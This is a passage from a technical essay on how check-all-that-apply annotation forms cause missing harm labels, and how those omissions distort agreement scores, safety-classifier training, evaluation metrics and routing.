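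### Longer lists of labels

None of these experiments used a list as long as those in the 14- and 24-category harm taxonomies. The 2025 experiment on company emissions figures, described earlier, varied how much work it took to reject a figure, not the number of labels.

Stureborg and colleagues (2023) studied a more complicated set of labels, a hierarchy of concerns about vaccines that included "Health risks" and "Issues with research". Crowdworkers read passages from anti-vaccination websites and labelled each one with the concerns it raised. Their answers were closer to the correct labels when the labelling scheme used the hierarchy.

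This is more direct evidence of accuracy than the tweet experiments provide, because Stureborg and colleagues could compare the answers with reference labels. It doesn't necessarily mean that the hierarchy reduced satisficing, since grouping related concerns could also have helped people who were already trying hard to understand the labels.

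## Predicting which harm labels go missing, and testing the prediction

The experiments with annotators used short lists, so they can't show what happens on a form with 14 harm categories. A simple model can combine the findings about order, attention and stopping early into predictions for a longer list. The model below uses invented numbers, so it can suggest which labels are likely to go missing most often, but not how many are missing from any real dataset.

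### A model of omissions

Suppose an annotator works down a check-all list of 14 categories. For each harm that applies to the message, the chance of a tick is:

P(tick) = r × d × 0.8ᵏ

- r is the chance that the annotator properly reads the option. It falls in equal steps from 1.0 at the top of the list to 0.7 at the bottom.
- d is the chance that the annotator recognises the harm after reading the option. It starts at 0.9 for every category.
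- k is the number of boxes the annotator has already ticked for this message. Each tick cuts the chance of another by a fifth, because the annotator may feel they have done enough.

The model leaves out false ticks, so it can only lose labels.

Ji and colleagues' BeaverTails paper lists hate speech first, drugs and weapons sixth, and self-harm twelfth. Suppose a form used that order, and all three categories applied to a chatbot's answer because it insulted an ethnic group, explained where to buy banned pills and encouraged the reader to overdose.

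For hate speech, r is 1.0, so the chance of a tick is 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90. For drugs, r is 0.885, so the chance is 0.80 if the annotator left hate speech blank and 0.64 if they ticked it. Since 90% of annotators tick hate speech, the average is 0.65. For self-harm, r is 0.746, and averaging over whether the annotator ticked hate speech, drugs, both or neither gives 0.48.

| Harm | Position | Chance of a tick if it is the only harm | Chance of a tick if all three apply |
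|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Drugs and weapons | 6 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Self-harm | 12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Annotators would record about two of the three labels on average, and only a quarter would record all three. The loss of about a third is close to the 30% that the survey experiments imply, but this is not evidence for the model, because the numbers in the example are invented and others would give a different loss.

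### Second and third harms

The model predicts that annotators miss second and third harms more often than first ones, partly because of position. An annotator would miss self-harm 33% of the time even if it were the only harm in the message, and the two earlier harms raise that to 52%.

Survey evidence supports this only indirectly, because researchers rarely know how many options truly apply to each person. Counts of second labels have the same weakness. Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants label 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three of eight emotions, as reported in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*. One assistant gave 1,593 sentences a first emotion, 1,258 a second and 443 a third. The decline could mean only that few sentences express three emotions.

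Comparing annotators on the same text is more informative. Two of the assistants added a second emotion to 79% and 88% of the sentences they labelled. The third labelled only 184 sentences and added a second emotion to 13 of them, or 7%. Ohman and Koufakou concluded that she had not really engaged with the task, partly because the sentences she labelled were not the most emotional.

The most direct evidence that finding one thing makes people miss another comes from visual search. Radiologists who spot one abnormality in a scan are more likely to miss a second, an effect known as satisfaction of search. Researchers have studied the effect for over 50 years (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*).

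Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked 60 people to find semi-transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests. Each picture contained up to two faces, some obvious and some faint. People found 58.3% of the faint faces when there was no other face in the picture, but only 48.1% when there was also an obvious one. They found 95% of the obvious faces either way. In a smaller test with 18 radiologists, the figure for faint faces fell from 68.5% to 50.0%.

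Many people seem to have stopped too soon. When people missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found the obvious face and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. People who tended to keep looking after finding an obvious face also showed a smaller effect.

The fall from 58.3% to 48.1% is a reduction of about a sixth, close to the fifth assumed in the model for each tick. But people looking for faces among trees don't have a list of categories to remind them what to look for, so the size of the effect may not be the same in labelling.

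Hollingworth and colleagues describe two other possible causes of misses besides stopping early. People may look for things similar to what they have already found, or the first find may use up attention they need for the second. An annotator who has spotted a threat might look for more signs of violence and overlook the request for a passcode. A yes/no form should help people who would have stopped reading, but it might do less for someone who reads "Privacy violation" while still thinking about the threat.

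### Subtle harms and low positions

If the chatbot only hints at an overdose and annotators recognise the hint 60% of the time, the model predicts that they will tick self-harm 45% of the time when it is the only harm and 32% of the time when all three apply. Categories that are both subtle and low on the list should therefore lose the most labels.

Surveys provide good evidence that position in a list can matter, although the effect varies a lot between questions. The forest experiment supports the idea that people miss subtle things more often. Neither shows that the effects of position and subtlety multiply, as the model assumes. People may read the whole list more carefully when a message seems ambiguous, which would make position matter less for subtle harms.

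The tweet experiment by Kern and colleagues also conflicts with part of the model, because the second label on their check-all list did not lose a larger share of its ticks than the first.

It may be more realistic to assume that annotators first tick the most obvious harm, wherever it is in the list, and then consider the others less carefully. This would fit the forest experiment, where people took about 3 seconds to find an obvious face and 7 or 8 to find a faint one. In this version of the model, an obvious harm would probably be ticked even near the bottom of the list, so position would matter mainly for subtle harms, which could be missed even near the top.

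### Pairs of harms

If annotators leave out second harms, a dataset will contain too few examples with two labels. Suppose that of 1,000 chatbot answers, 200 contain hate speech and 200 encourage self-harm, including 100 that do both. Under the original model, with no other harms present, annotators would record hate speech in 180 answers, self-harm in 122 and both in 48. Only 27% of the answers labelled as hate speech would also have the self-harm label, instead of the true 50%. The correlation between the categories would fall from 0.38 to 0.21.

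Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between hate speech and discrimination in BeaverTails. The true figure could be higher if annotators often ticked one and skipped the other. But omissions don't always lower correlations. If half the annotators ticked every harm in the example and the other half ticked nothing, the correlation would rise from 0.38 to 0.44, because annotators who omitted one label would also omit the other. The number of pairs would still fall by half, so a test should count pairs as well as calculate correlations.

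There is no direct evidence for this prediction yet. Kern and colleagues report how often annotators used each label on each form, but not how often they gave both labels to the same tweet. They have published the individual annotations, so other researchers could check.

### The safe/unsafe verdict

An annotator needs to find only one harm to call a message unsafe, but has to rule out every category to call it safe. Missing labels should therefore rarely change the verdict when a message contains an obvious harm. In the worked example, the chance that an annotator leaves all three boxes blank is 0.7%. If self-harm is the only harm, the chance rises to 33%, or 55% if the self-harm is also subtle.

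The forest experiment shows the same pattern. People found no face in 3.6% of the pictures that had both an obvious and a faint face, and in 41.7% of those that had only a faint one. The evidence for harm labels is weaker. The students in Jo and Wojcieszak's project agreed more about whether a video was harmful than about most single categories, as the model predicts, but this may instead be because they found the categories harder to tell apart.

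A project could therefore have accurate verdicts overall and still miss many messages whose only harm is subtle. To find out, it would have to measure accuracy on these messages separately, because messages with obvious harms will dominate the average.

### Borderline cases on a yes/no form

On a yes/no form, annotators can't stop after marking one harm, so the model predicts fewer missing labels. But annotators may also say "yes" to harms that barely apply, and the model doesn't account for this.

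Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages clearly violate someone's privacy and another 100 are borderline. With a check-all list, annotators might tick 60% of the clear cases and 10% of the borderline ones, producing 40 labels. With yes/no questions, they might say "yes" to 90% of the clear cases and 40% of the borderline ones, producing 85 labels. The label rate would more than double, but only 15 of the 45 additional labels would be for clear violations. Whether the other 30 were mistakes would depend on the annotation guidelines.

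Survey evidence gives some support to this prediction. In the British interviews about poverty, people who were torn tended to say "yes". The experiment on types of hate speech also found more labels on tweets that experts considered harmless, though it changed the options rather than the yes/no format. A habit of clicking "no" on a long form could have the opposite effect.

Adding an "unsure" answer would show how many cases are borderline. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes a task in which annotators looked at images of digits and answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers asked about each digit separately because of survey findings about satisficing on check-all lists.

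### Why agreement can hide missing labels

Projects usually check the quality of their labels by measuring how often annotators agree. This can't detect omissions that annotators share. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 messages, 50 of which contain a privacy violation:

| What happens | Violations each annotator records | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find every violation | 50 | 100% | 1.00 |
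| Each misses a different, random half | 25 | 97.5% | 0.49 |
| Both miss the same half | 25 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Neither ever reads the option | 0 | 100% | Undefined |

Chance-corrected agreement falls when annotators omit labels at random. But when both annotators overlook the same subtle cases, they score the same as two perfect annotators.

Raw agreement is also high for rare categories because annotators agree mostly by leaving the label blank. In an example from *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), three people labelled four sentences from news articles with 31 types of bias. Raw agreement was 91.4%, but it fell to 75.8% without the 20 types that no one used.

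Agreement scores corrected for chance still depend on the correction method. For the same four sentences, three common methods gave 0.23, 0.83 and 0.90. When Menzner and Leidner removed the unused types, the two high scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65, while the low one stayed the same. The method behind the low score gives no weight to a label that nobody uses, and the other two count it as perfect agreement. If every annotator skipped the last category on a harm form, the first method would therefore not detect the omission, and the other two would give a higher score because of it.

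Menzner and Leidner recommend publishing each category's label rate and agreement, and stating whether annotators were supposed to consider every category. Their example is an engineer's checklist of aircraft defects. Most boxes should stay blank, and the blanks are useful if the engineer considered each defect. With a check-all-that-apply list of harms, a project usually can't tell whether its annotators considered each category.

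How a project treats blanks can also change its agreement scores considerably. The assistants who labelled Hemingway could select "no emotion", so a blank did not necessarily mean that they had found none. The least active assistant's agreement score with one of the others was 0.08 when Ohman and Koufakou counted blanks as "no", and 0.39 when they compared only the sentences she had labelled.

Repeating the task with the same form doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the five-form experiment. A model's median agreement with itself was 0.91 when it repeated the task with the same instructions and layout, but fell to 0.76 when the researchers changed the layout or other parts of the task. A project that tested only one version could have mistaken the 0.91 for evidence that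 its labels did not depend on the design.

Reiter and colleagues also reanalysed the human labels. Across the five forms, the variance in label rates was 13 to 15 times as large as they would expect from the choice of tweets alone. Different people used each form, so part of that variation came from the annotators. Labelling more tweets with a single form would not have revealed any variation between forms.

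### Separating the form from the messages

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a more general way to think about labelling errors. They start with the true label for an item and divide the error into three parts:

error = β (item) + ρ (annotator) + σ (situation)

Item error comes from messages that are hard for everyone, such as an ambiguous joke. Annotator error comes from lasting differences between people, such as knowledge of slang or a habit of labelling strictly. Situational error comes from things that change from moment to moment, such as tiredness. These parts add up to a score, which a curve converts into the probability of a correct label.

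Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and two months later they reviewed their own and each other's answers. When the group's consensus counted as correct, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30) or rounds (0.22). When the answers each person later accepted counted as correct, errors varied mostly between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). So whether errors seem to come from the items or the annotators depends partly on which answers count as correct. With only four annotators, the estimates of differences between people are rough.

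The model has no separate term for the effect of the form, and Chew and colleagues leave adding one to future work. Suppose annotators correctly tick privacy violations 62% of the time. On a common version of the curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), this corresponds to a score of s = 0.5. The violations may be fairly hard to recognise, with a score of 0.5 on any form. Or they may be easier to recognise, with a score of 1.0, but lose 0.5 because they are at the bottom of the list. Both explanations predict the same labels, so adding messages or annotators would not show which is right.

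The project can tell these explanations apart only by also trying a form with the category at the top of the list. If the violations are hard to recognise, annotators will still find 62% of them. If position was the problem, they will find 73%. Without this comparison, a project might spend weeks rewriting its definition of privacy when it only needed to move the box up the list.

Omissions that most annotators share may not show up as errors. In the test with sentence pairs, Chew and colleagues used the consensus as the correct answer in one of their analyses. By that standard, if most harm annotators leave privacy unticked, the few who tick it will seem mistaken.

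### An experiment within a labelling project

A project can test the predictions by randomly assigning some of its annotators to four versions of the form: a check-all list and a set of yes/no questions, each in the usual order and in reverse. Every group should label the same messages with the same definitions, pay and number of screens. Kern and colleagues provide a useful template, including a check that their five groups had similar demographics. Giving one version to two separate groups would show how much labels differ when only the people change.

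| Prediction | What to compare | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Second harms lose more labels | Ticks for a subtle harm with and without an obvious one in the message | Annotators tick it equally often |
| Low positions lose more labels | The usual order and the reverse | Label rates don't change when categories move |
| Datasets contain too few pairs | Pairs confirmed by experts on the list and the yes/no form | Both forms produce the same number |
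| The verdict survives if one harm is obvious | Unsafe messages with an obvious harm and those with only a subtle one | Annotators wrongly call both kinds safe equally often |
| Yes/no questions add false labels | Labels that experts reject on each form | The yes/no form produces no more of them |

To test the first prediction, the project needs pairs of nearly identical messages. Hollingworth and colleagues used three versions of each forest picture, with the obvious face, the faint face or both, and showed each person only one. The project could similarly remove the threat from the landlord message but keep the request for the passcode. The match would not be perfect, because asking for a passcode is a milder violation without a threat.

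A simple test using click records would be biased. The project would take the messages where annotators ticked the obvious harm first and measure how often they went on to tick the subtle one. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) show in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that this kind of calculation leaves out the cases where people noticed the subtle target first, which tend to be the easiest ones. In two of their own datasets, the subsequent search miss effect was no longer significant after they corrected for this. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction, and their effect remained.

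### How many annotators it takes

The number of messages depends on how large a difference the project wants to detect. For two label rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number of independently labelled messages needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The test needs about 2,200 messages in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a label rate of 5% from one of 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 0.5% from 0.7%, for a rarer harm, takes about 23,400 per group. Testing 14 categories at once also increases the risk of a false alarm, and a simple correction for this raises the 2,200 to about 4,000 per group.

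Labels from the same person are not independent, because some people use a category more freely than others. To allow for this, a project can multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of messages per person and ICC is the share of variation due to differences between people. If that share is 3%, as in the 2022 experiment on tweets, and each person labels 50 messages, each group needs about 5,500 labelled messages from 109 people. Even if each person labelled thousands of messages, the project would need more than 66 people per group.

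A team of twelve, like the one behind Aegis 2.0, is therefore too small to split into groups. Instead, each member could use both forms, in random order and on different messages, so that strict and lenient annotators contribute equally to both. However, people who start with the yes/no form may keep considering every category when they switch to the list, which would make the formats look more alike than they are.

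Comparing the average number of labels per message takes fewer messages. If annotators averaged 1.0 labels on the list and 1.2 on the yes/no form, with a standard deviation of 1, about 390 messages per group would be enough to detect the difference, before allowing for differences between annotators. Testing whether the yes/no format reduces the effect of order would take about four times as many messages if that reduction were as large as the difference between the formats.

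### Checking the extra labels

Experts need to review the extra labels to find out how many are correct. Suppose both groups label the same 2,200 messages, and the privacy label appears on 110 with the list and 154 with the yes/no form. If 90 messages have it on both forms, 20 have it only on the list and 64 only on the yes/no form. Experts might accept 10 of the 20 and 40 of the 64. Switching to yes/no questions would then add a net 30 correct labels and 14 false ones. If the experts had reviewed only the 64, they would have overestimated these increases as 40 and 24.

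The experts should not know which form produced a label, and they should judge one category at a time so that they don't take the same shortcuts as the annotators. They should also review a random sample of the messages that did not get the label on either form, because both groups of annotators may have missed the most subtle violations, and comparing the forms would not reveal those.

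## What missing labels do to a safety classifier

Many projects collect several annotations of each message and combine them before training a classifier. How they combine the annotations affects how many omissions end up in the training data.

### Combining three annotators

In the worked example of a chatbot answer with three harms, an annotator's chance of ticking the label was 0.90 for hate speech, 0.65 for drugs and weapons, and 0.48 for self-harm. Suppose three annotators label that answer independently, each with the same chance p of ticking a given label. Under a majority vote, the dataset keeps the label if at least two of them tick it, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. If one tick is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)³.

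| Harm | One annotator | Majority vote | Any tick counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Drugs and weapons | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Self-harm | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

The majority vote helps with harms that most annotators tick, but not with self-harm. Adding annotators would make the vote drop the self-harm label more often, because voting reinforces whatever most annotators do. With ten annotators and a requirement of six ticks, the vote would keep the label only 33% of the time.

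The looser rule recovers most of the omissions but also keeps every false tick. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages encourage self-harm, and each annotator ticks the category in 48% of those and, by mistake, in 2% of the other 950. The majority vote would produce about 24 correct labels and 1 false one, and the looser rule about 43 correct and 56 false. If all 14 categories on a form had the same error rate, the looser rule would give at least one label to 57% of completely harmless messages.

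A project can also combine safety labels by one rule and harm categories by another. Ghosh and colleagues used three language models to label the chatbot responses in Aegis 2.0. They took a majority vote on whether each response was safe, then kept every harm category that any of the three models had assigned. This limits false categories to responses that at least two models labeled unsafe.

All these figures assume that annotators make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that half of the self-harm messages are obvious, with a tick chance of 86%, and half are subtle, with a tick chance of 10%. The average chance is still 48%, but the looser rule would recover 63% of the labels instead of 86%, and nearly all the missing labels would be on subtle messages.

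### What a score means when labels are missing

A classifier usually gives a message a score between 0 and 1 for each category and flags the message if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. With enough training data, the score approaches the share of similar messages that have the label. As *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out, a classifier trained on incomplete labels therefore estimates the chance that an example is labelled, not the chance that it is positive. If there are no false labels:

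learned score = chance the label was kept × true probability of harm

Suppose every message that encourages self-harm has a 0.47 chance of keeping its self-harm label. Even a message that certainly encourages self-harm would get a score of only 0.47, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would never flag anything for self-harm. But the classifier would still rank messages correctly, because the formula multiplies every true probability by the same number. A developer who knew that number could fix the problem by lowering the threshold to 0.235, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.5.

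False labels change the formula. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a version that covers both kinds of error:

learned score = (1 − m) × h + f × (1 − h)

Here h is the true probability of harm, m is the chance that a true label goes missing, and f is the chance that a harmless message gets a false label.

This formula helps explain why some tests of noisy labels are more reassuring than they should be. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small safety classifier on 127,465 conversations. Its average F1, a measure of accuracy explained below, fell only from 83.04 to 80.56 when Na flipped 30% of the labels at random. But Na flipped labels in both directions. When m and f are both 0.3, a certainly harmful message scores 0.7, a certainly harmless one scores 0.3, and a borderline one still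 scores 0.5, so the usual threshold of 0.5 works. If 30% of true labels are missing and there are no false ones, a message must be 71% likely to be harmful to score 0.5.

Na also corrupted verdicts on whether a prompt or response was harmful and whether the chatbot had refused, rather than harm categories. The experiment is good evidence that a safety classifier can withstand random mistakes in those verdicts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of annotators systematically leaving categories blank.

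### When omissions depend on the message

The chance of keeping a label probably varies from message to message. In the model of omissions, an annotator ticks self-harm 67% of the time when it is the only harm, so a majority vote keeps the label 75% of the time. When hate speech and drugs are also present, the vote keeps the self-harm label only 47% of the time.

A message that certainly encourages self-harm and also contains the other two harms would then score 0.47. A message with no other harms that is only 70% likely to encourage self-harm would score about 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag only the second message. Lowering the threshold to 0.47 would catch both, but would also flag messages with no other harms that are only 63% likely to encourage self-harm.

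The ranking can stay correct even when annotators omit labels more often on some messages than on others. Menon and colleagues prove that the correct order is preserved if mistakes are most common on the examples that are hardest to classify and some other conditions hold. If annotators missed self-harm only because the hints were faint, faint cases would lose more of their score than clear ones, and the order would stay the same. The order changes when omissions depend on something else, such as which other harms are in the message.

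The effect of a category's position on the form is easier to correct than the effect of other harms in the same message. If every annotator sees self-harm twelfth on the list, its position affects all self-harm messages in roughly the same way, so a lower threshold for that category would correct much of the error. The effect of other harms varies from message to message, so a single threshold can't correct it.

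The classifier may also learn that one harm is evidence against another. Suppose the training data contain 200 messages that encourage self-harm, and half also contain hate speech and advice on buying drugs. After the majority vote, 75 of the 100 messages with no other harm have the self-harm label, but only 47 of the other 100 do. If the self-harm wording is the same in both halves, only the slurs and drug terms can account for the lower rate, so training gives them a negative weight for self-harm. In a simple logistic model, a message that would score 0.50 for self-harm on its own would score 0.23 with the other two harms added.

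In real data, some harms often occur together, which pushes the weight in the other direction. The classifier may then only underestimate how strongly the harms are linked.

Some training sets omit labels by design. *GLiGuard* (2026) used a language model to assign one of 14 harm categories to each unsafe example in its safety classifier's training data, so any second harm is unlabeled. In the benchmark by Mo and colleagues, which draws partly on the same collection of examples, 35% of unsafe examples have two or more categories. Keeping only one category per example would discard at least 26% of the benchmark's labels.

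### Why a test set can hide the fault

Developers normally hold back some of their labelled data to test the classifier. If the test labels came from the same form as the training labels, they will probably have the same gaps.

Suppose a test set contains 100 messages that encourage self-harm, but only 47 of them have the label. The classifier flags 45 of those 47 and 20 of the 53 unlabelled ones. Its measured recall (the share of labelled cases it catches) is 96%, but its true recall is 65%. The test also counts the 20 correct flags on unlabelled messages as errors, which lowers the measured precision (the share of flags that are correct).

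Suppose the classifier also flags 10 harmless messages. The table compares it with another classifier that catches more of the unlabelled cases. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is best.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 47 labelled cases | 45 | 40 |
| Flags among the 53 unlabelled cases | 20 | 40 |
| Flags on harmless messages | 10 | 10 |
| Measured recall | 96% | 85% |
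| True recall | 65% | 80% |
| Measured precision | 60% | 44% |
| True precision | 87% | 89% |
| Measured F1 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| True F1 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Classifier A's measured F1 happens to match its true F1, because its inflated recall and understated precision cancel out. But a developer who compared the two classifiers' measured F1 scores would choose A, even though B is better on every true measure.

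This has also happened with e-commerce data. *From Lazy to Prolific* (2024) found that F1 could favour "lazy" models, which predict few labels, when the test examples had few recorded labels.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, describe a similar problem with toxic prompts. In one of their examples, a user announces plans to trade sexual material involving children. The prompt's only label in the test data is illegal activity, so a model that also predicts child exploitation is penalized for a correct prediction.

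The direction of the error depends on which labels are missing. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, studied the case in which the labelled cases are a random sample of all true cases. Measured recall is then correct on average, because the classifier should catch the same share of labelled and unlabelled cases. Precision looks too low, and so does the AUC, the measure of ranking. If α is the share of unlabelled messages that are actually harmful, the true AUC is:

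AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α)

In the example, 53 of the 953 unlabelled messages are harmful, so α is 5.6%. The correction is small because the harm is rare, so a measured AUC of 0.90 would mean a true AUC of 0.92.

Classifier A breaks the assumption, since it catches 96% of the labelled cases but only 38% of the unlabelled ones. With its results, the formula by Jain and colleagues for the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged would give −2.3%. A developer could tell from this impossible result that the omissions aren't random, but would need a good estimate of α to get it.

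Some evidence also suggests that using the same form for training and testing doesn't always inflate a classifier's scores. Kern and colleagues tested models trained on labels from each of their five forms against labels from all five. The models did not score higher when the training and test forms matched.

One explanation is that a model can reproduce only omissions that follow a pattern in the text. If annotators skip labels haphazardly, the model can't predict which ones will be missing from the test set, and the gaps lower its score. Annotators also had less to miss with only two labels. On a longer form, they could miss subtle harms and harms in mixed messages more consistently, and the test set might then hide more of the damage. The experiments described here didn't test this.

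### Treating blanks as unknown

Some training methods try to account for missing labels without collecting new ones. Positive-unlabelled learning, for example, treats a tick as proof of harm and a blank as unknown.

If the chance of keeping a label is constant, the developer can correct for missing labels by dividing every score by that chance. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, explain why it is hard to estimate. As with a list in one fixed order, a low label rate could mean either that the harm is rare or that it is common and annotators often miss it, so the developer needs a further assumption. For example, the developer could assume that some kinds of message always contain the harm. The classifier's scores for those messages should then be close to the chance of keeping a label.

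Bekker and colleagues also cover the case where some messages are more likely than others to keep their label. If a labelled message had a chance e of keeping its label, their method counts it as 1/e positive examples and subtracts (1/e − 1) negative ones. Suppose 100 similar messages all encourage self-harm, but only 47 have the label. With e = 0.47, each labelled message counts as 2.13 positives, for a total of 100. The 53 unlabelled messages count as negatives, but the method subtracts 1.13 negatives for each labelled message, or 53 in total, which leaves none. The classifier therefore learns that all 100 messages encourage self-harm.

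The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of e. If the developer used 0.75, the rate for messages with no other harm, the same data would amount to 63 positives and 37 negatives. Bekker and colleagues expect underestimates to do more damage than overestimates, because underestimates make the model treat the harm as more common than it is.

A developer can't estimate a separate e for every message, since a blank could mean either a missed harm or no harm. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that e depends on fewer features of the example than the harm does. In their experiments, estimating e from the data gave better classifiers than treating it as constant. For harm labels, e might depend only on how many other harms are in the message. This assumption would account for annotators who stop early but not for those who miss subtle cases, because the same wording determines both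 how subtle a harm is and whether it is present.

These methods also rely on every tick being correct. In *Protect* (2025), a language model checked the labels for a set of safety classifiers and changed about 21% of them. Most of the changes removed false positives, especially in the text data. The checking model may have made mistakes too, but a project with that many doubtful labels can't treat every tick as proof of harm.

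*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared existing positive-unlabelled learning algorithms under the same conditions. None was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple ones did well. Many had previously been tuned on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings) that included confirmed negatives, which defeats the purpose of learning without them.

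Wang and colleagues also found that many algorithms make the wrong assumption about their data. Some assume that the unlabelled examples are a fresh sample of all messages. In an annotation project, they are the messages left after annotators have labelled some of the harmful ones. If 10% of messages encourage self-harm and 47% of those have the label, only 5.6% of the unlabelled messages encourage self-harm. Algorithms that assumed 10% performed much worse on data like this unless Wang and colleagues corrected for the difference.

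### Filling in the missing labels

Other methods change how the classifier learns from a blank. For a blank, the standard loss (the penalty that training reduces) is −ln(1 − score), which is 0.11 for a score of 0.1 and 2.30 for a score of 0.9. If the label is missing by mistake, the loss therefore heavily penalises a correct high score.

Losses designed for missing labels can reduce the penalty when the classifier confidently predicts a harm that was left blank, or treat the blank as a tick. *Simple and Robust Loss Design for Multi-Label Learning with Missing Labels* (2021) uses a setting close to a check-all form, where some positive labels are missing and no blank is a confirmed negative. These losses work if most high-scoring blanks are omissions. They could also teach the classifier to flag harmless messages that look harmful, such as a news report that quotes a threat. They do little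 for a harm that the classifier has learned to score low because other harms are present.

A project can also infer missing labels from the ones annotators gave. According to *Exploring Partial Multi-Label Learning via Integrating Semantic Co-occurrence Knowledge* (2025), early researchers often treated missing labels as negative, which could bias the model, while later methods use relationships between labels to fill them in. If hate speech and self-harm often appear together, a message labelled for one is more likely to be given the other. But a check-all form could make the pair look less common than it is, so a project that learned the relationship from labels collected that way would recover too few of the missing ones.

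Kou and colleagues avoided this by collecting better labels for part of their data. They had six experts choose the most obvious of 15 categories for each of 88,762 training examples. They then had ten experts tick every category that applied to each of 15,063 other examples, which they used for tuning and testing.

The method first gives similar examples similar soft labels, which are degrees of membership in each category rather than a yes or no. It then marks the highest-ranked training examples in each category as positive, up to that category's rate in the fully labelled tuning data. If 8% of the tuning data has a label, the top 8% of training examples get it. Finally, the method uses the same tuning data to learn which categories occur together.

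The table shows the results for RoBERTa, an older language model. Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks examples within each category, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Dataset | Standard loss | Best rival method | Method by Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 0.238 | 0.445 | 0.503 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.106 | 0.298 | 0.306 |
| Hate speech | 0.093 | 0.168 | 0.206 |

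All three scores in the last column are far above those for the standard loss, but the gain over the best rival is small for chatbot responses. The results also depend on the model. With GPT-2, the standard loss scored 0.347 on user prompts, and a rival method did slightly better than Kou and colleagues' method on chatbot responses (0.276 versus 0.271). They don't report results for a model trained on complete labels, so we can't tell how much of the performance lost to missing labels their method recovered.

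They also prove that filling in labels gives better results than training on one label per example, assuming that filling in labels is at least as reliable as treating every blank as a negative. A project would need to check that assumption.

The fully labelled data may have gaps too. The ten experts ticked every category that applied, and Kou and colleagues kept the labels that won a majority vote, about 1.6 per example. If most of the experts overlooked the same subtle harms, the method would learn rates that are too low and omit those labels from the training data as well.

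### Estimating how often labels go wrong

A developer who knows how often labels go missing and how often they are false can correct the scores directly. Researchers call a table of these rates a noise-transition matrix. Menon and colleagues give the correction, which is their earlier formula turned round:

true probability = (learned score − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose 53% of true self-harm labels go missing and 2% of harmless messages get a false one. A score of 0.40 then corresponds to a true probability of 0.84, and a score of 0.05 to 0.07. If the developer ignored the false labels and divided each score by 0.47, the results would be 0.85 and 0.11. False labels therefore matter most for low scores, and most messages have low scores when the harm is rare.

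The project can estimate the rates by having experts relabel a random sample, but this is expensive for rare harms. If a harm is in 5% of messages, experts have to read about 2,000 to find 100 true cases. If 47 of those have the label, the estimated rate is 47%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Within that range, and assuming no false labels, a score of 0.40 could mean a true probability of 0.70, or the formula could give a result above 1.

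The rates may also depend on which other harms are present. With 14 categories, there are 8,192 possible combinations of the other 13, and no project could estimate separate rates for all of them. A project could more realistically estimate one set of rates for messages with a single harm and another for messages with several, though experts would have to sort the messages into those groups.

### Consequences for a deployed classifier

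The effect with the best evidence is that the classifier misses categories. Kou and colleagues gave their method between 10% and 50% of the true labels for user prompts, and its average precision rose steadily as it received more. In one example, a user wanted tips on breaking into someone's email. The full labels were malware and privacy violations, but a rival model predicted only privacy violations.

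Kou and colleagues, however, removed labels deliberately. There is less evidence that annotators' own omissions harm a classifier. It comes mainly from the experiment by Kern and colleagues, whose BERT models were worst at predicting offensive language when trained on labels from the check-all list. Applying either result to a 14-category form is an inference.

Missing labels could also cause routing errors. In RouteGuard, a system built by Mo and colleagues, a router model selects which of five specialised classifiers should examine a conversation. In their example of a calendar entry that tricks an assistant into unlocking a door, each of the three labels belongs to a different specialist. If annotators had left out the cyberattack label, the router would have learned not to call the cyber specialist, and that specialist would have learned to output "none". When no label is present, the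 router learns to skip every specialist and label the conversation safe.

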